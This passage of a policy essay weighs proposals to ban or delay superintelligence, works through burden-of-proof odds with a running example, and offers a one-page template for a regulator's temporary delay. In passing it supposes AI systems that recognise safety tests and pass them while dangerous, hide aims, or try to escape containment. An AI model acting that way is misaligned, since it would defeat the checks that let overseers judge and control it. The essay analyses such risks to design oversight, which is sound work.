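The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor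 traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it.

Both proposals would require developers to show that a system is safe, instead of requiring the government to show that it is dangerous. In the running example, shifting the burden of proof this way is reasonable only above the 16% threshold for a ban, or above 9% if a temporary delay is impossible.

But safety may be as hard to confirm as danger. If a conditional ban can be lifted only once safety is certain, it is in effect permanent, as it would be under the strictest precautionary principles.

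A standard expressed as odds is easier to meet. Suppose a regulator bans a system because it thinks there is a 20% probability of danger, and would approve it below 1%. The developer then needs evidence that favours safety by 25 to 1. A pass on the regulator's earlier test, which catches 80% of dangerous systems, favours safety by about 5 to 1. Two such tests would almost be enough if they were independent. If 90% of dangerous systems recognise the test and pass, the developer would need 34 independent tests, which is hardly realistic.

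More tests of the same kind therefore probably won't meet the burden of proof. The developer would do better to combine kinds of evidence that don't rely on the system's cooperation, such as a study of its internal workings and a demonstration that containment holds even if the model tries to escape.

The Statement calls for scientific consensus instead, which has the advantage that no single regulator has to judge the evidence. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that evidence probably won't settle the dispute, the ban would continue even after good evidence of safety appeared. The Statement's supporters could avoid this by naming the evidence they expect would persuade the experts. Public support is easier to measure and would answer Häggström's objection about consent, but it doesn't show whether a system is safe.

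A ban would also be hard to enforce. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman now say that OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender human control. The two positions are compatible, since a company can refuse to build something it can't stop others from building. But if only willing companies obey a ban, the most careless developer could end up in the lead.

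### A template with an end date

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues that adaptive regulation, in which officials regularly review and update the rules, should be the default for emerging technologies. The paper also warns that companies may find ways around a rule, which is another reason to revisit the trigger from time to time.

A review date isn't enough on its own, because each time one arrives, officials can find a reason to wait a little longer, like Bostrom's swimmer at the edge of cold water. They should also decide in advance what evidence would end the measure and what happens if nobody decides by the review date. In that case, a temporary delay should lapse, because otherwise it could become a permanent ban that nobody has justified.

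The template below fits on one page. The right-hand column gives the entries for the running example.

| Item | What to write | The developer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An event that could turn out not to happen, with a date | If the developer builds this system, it will irreversibly escape human control within a year of completion |
| Probability range | The lowest and highest credible estimates, and the one used | 0.38% to 3%, using 3% |
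| Cost of a false alarm | What the measure loses if the danger isn't real | 5, because a safe system is worth 95 instead of 100 |
| Cost of a missed alarm | What the measure would have saved if the danger is real | 500, because research would expose half of the dangerous systems |
| What delay will teach | A question, a method, and a way to tell whether the method works | Does this kind of training produce hidden aims? Researchers develop tests on existing models and count how many planted defects they catch |
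| Trigger | An observable event that starts the measure | Any developer, including a rival, applies to build a system that it expects to be more capable than any now running, whether or not it plans a release |
| Review date | A date, and what happens if nobody decides | 12 months after the application. The delay lapses unless the regulator renews it, which it may do once |
| Exit condition | The evidence that would end the measure or make it stricter | Approve the system if its probability of danger falls below 1%, and refuse it if the probability rises above 16% |

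If the probability of danger starts at 3%, evidence that favours safety by slightly more than 3 to 1 would end the delay, and evidence that favours danger by slightly more than 6 to 1 would turn the delay into a refusal. If a year of research finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.5%, which still justifies a second year if the research can again expose half of the remaining dangers. If the second year also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.8%, and the regulator should approve the system.

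The second year of delay is worthwhile only if the tests work. If they catch fewer than a fifth of the planted defects, and real defects are no easier to find, another year like the first would lose more than it saved. The delay should then end after 12 months, even though the probability would still be at least 2.4%, well above the 1% in the exit condition. With no useful research to wait for, the choice is between approval and permanent refusal, and refusal is better only if the probability is above 9%.

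People who dislike that result can say which entry they would change. If the regulator used 1.7%, the average of the two estimates, one year without a finding would bring the probability below 1% and end the delay. If it thought the catastrophe would be ten times worse, the threshold for refusal would fall from 16% to 1.9%, and the regulator would refuse the application on the first day.
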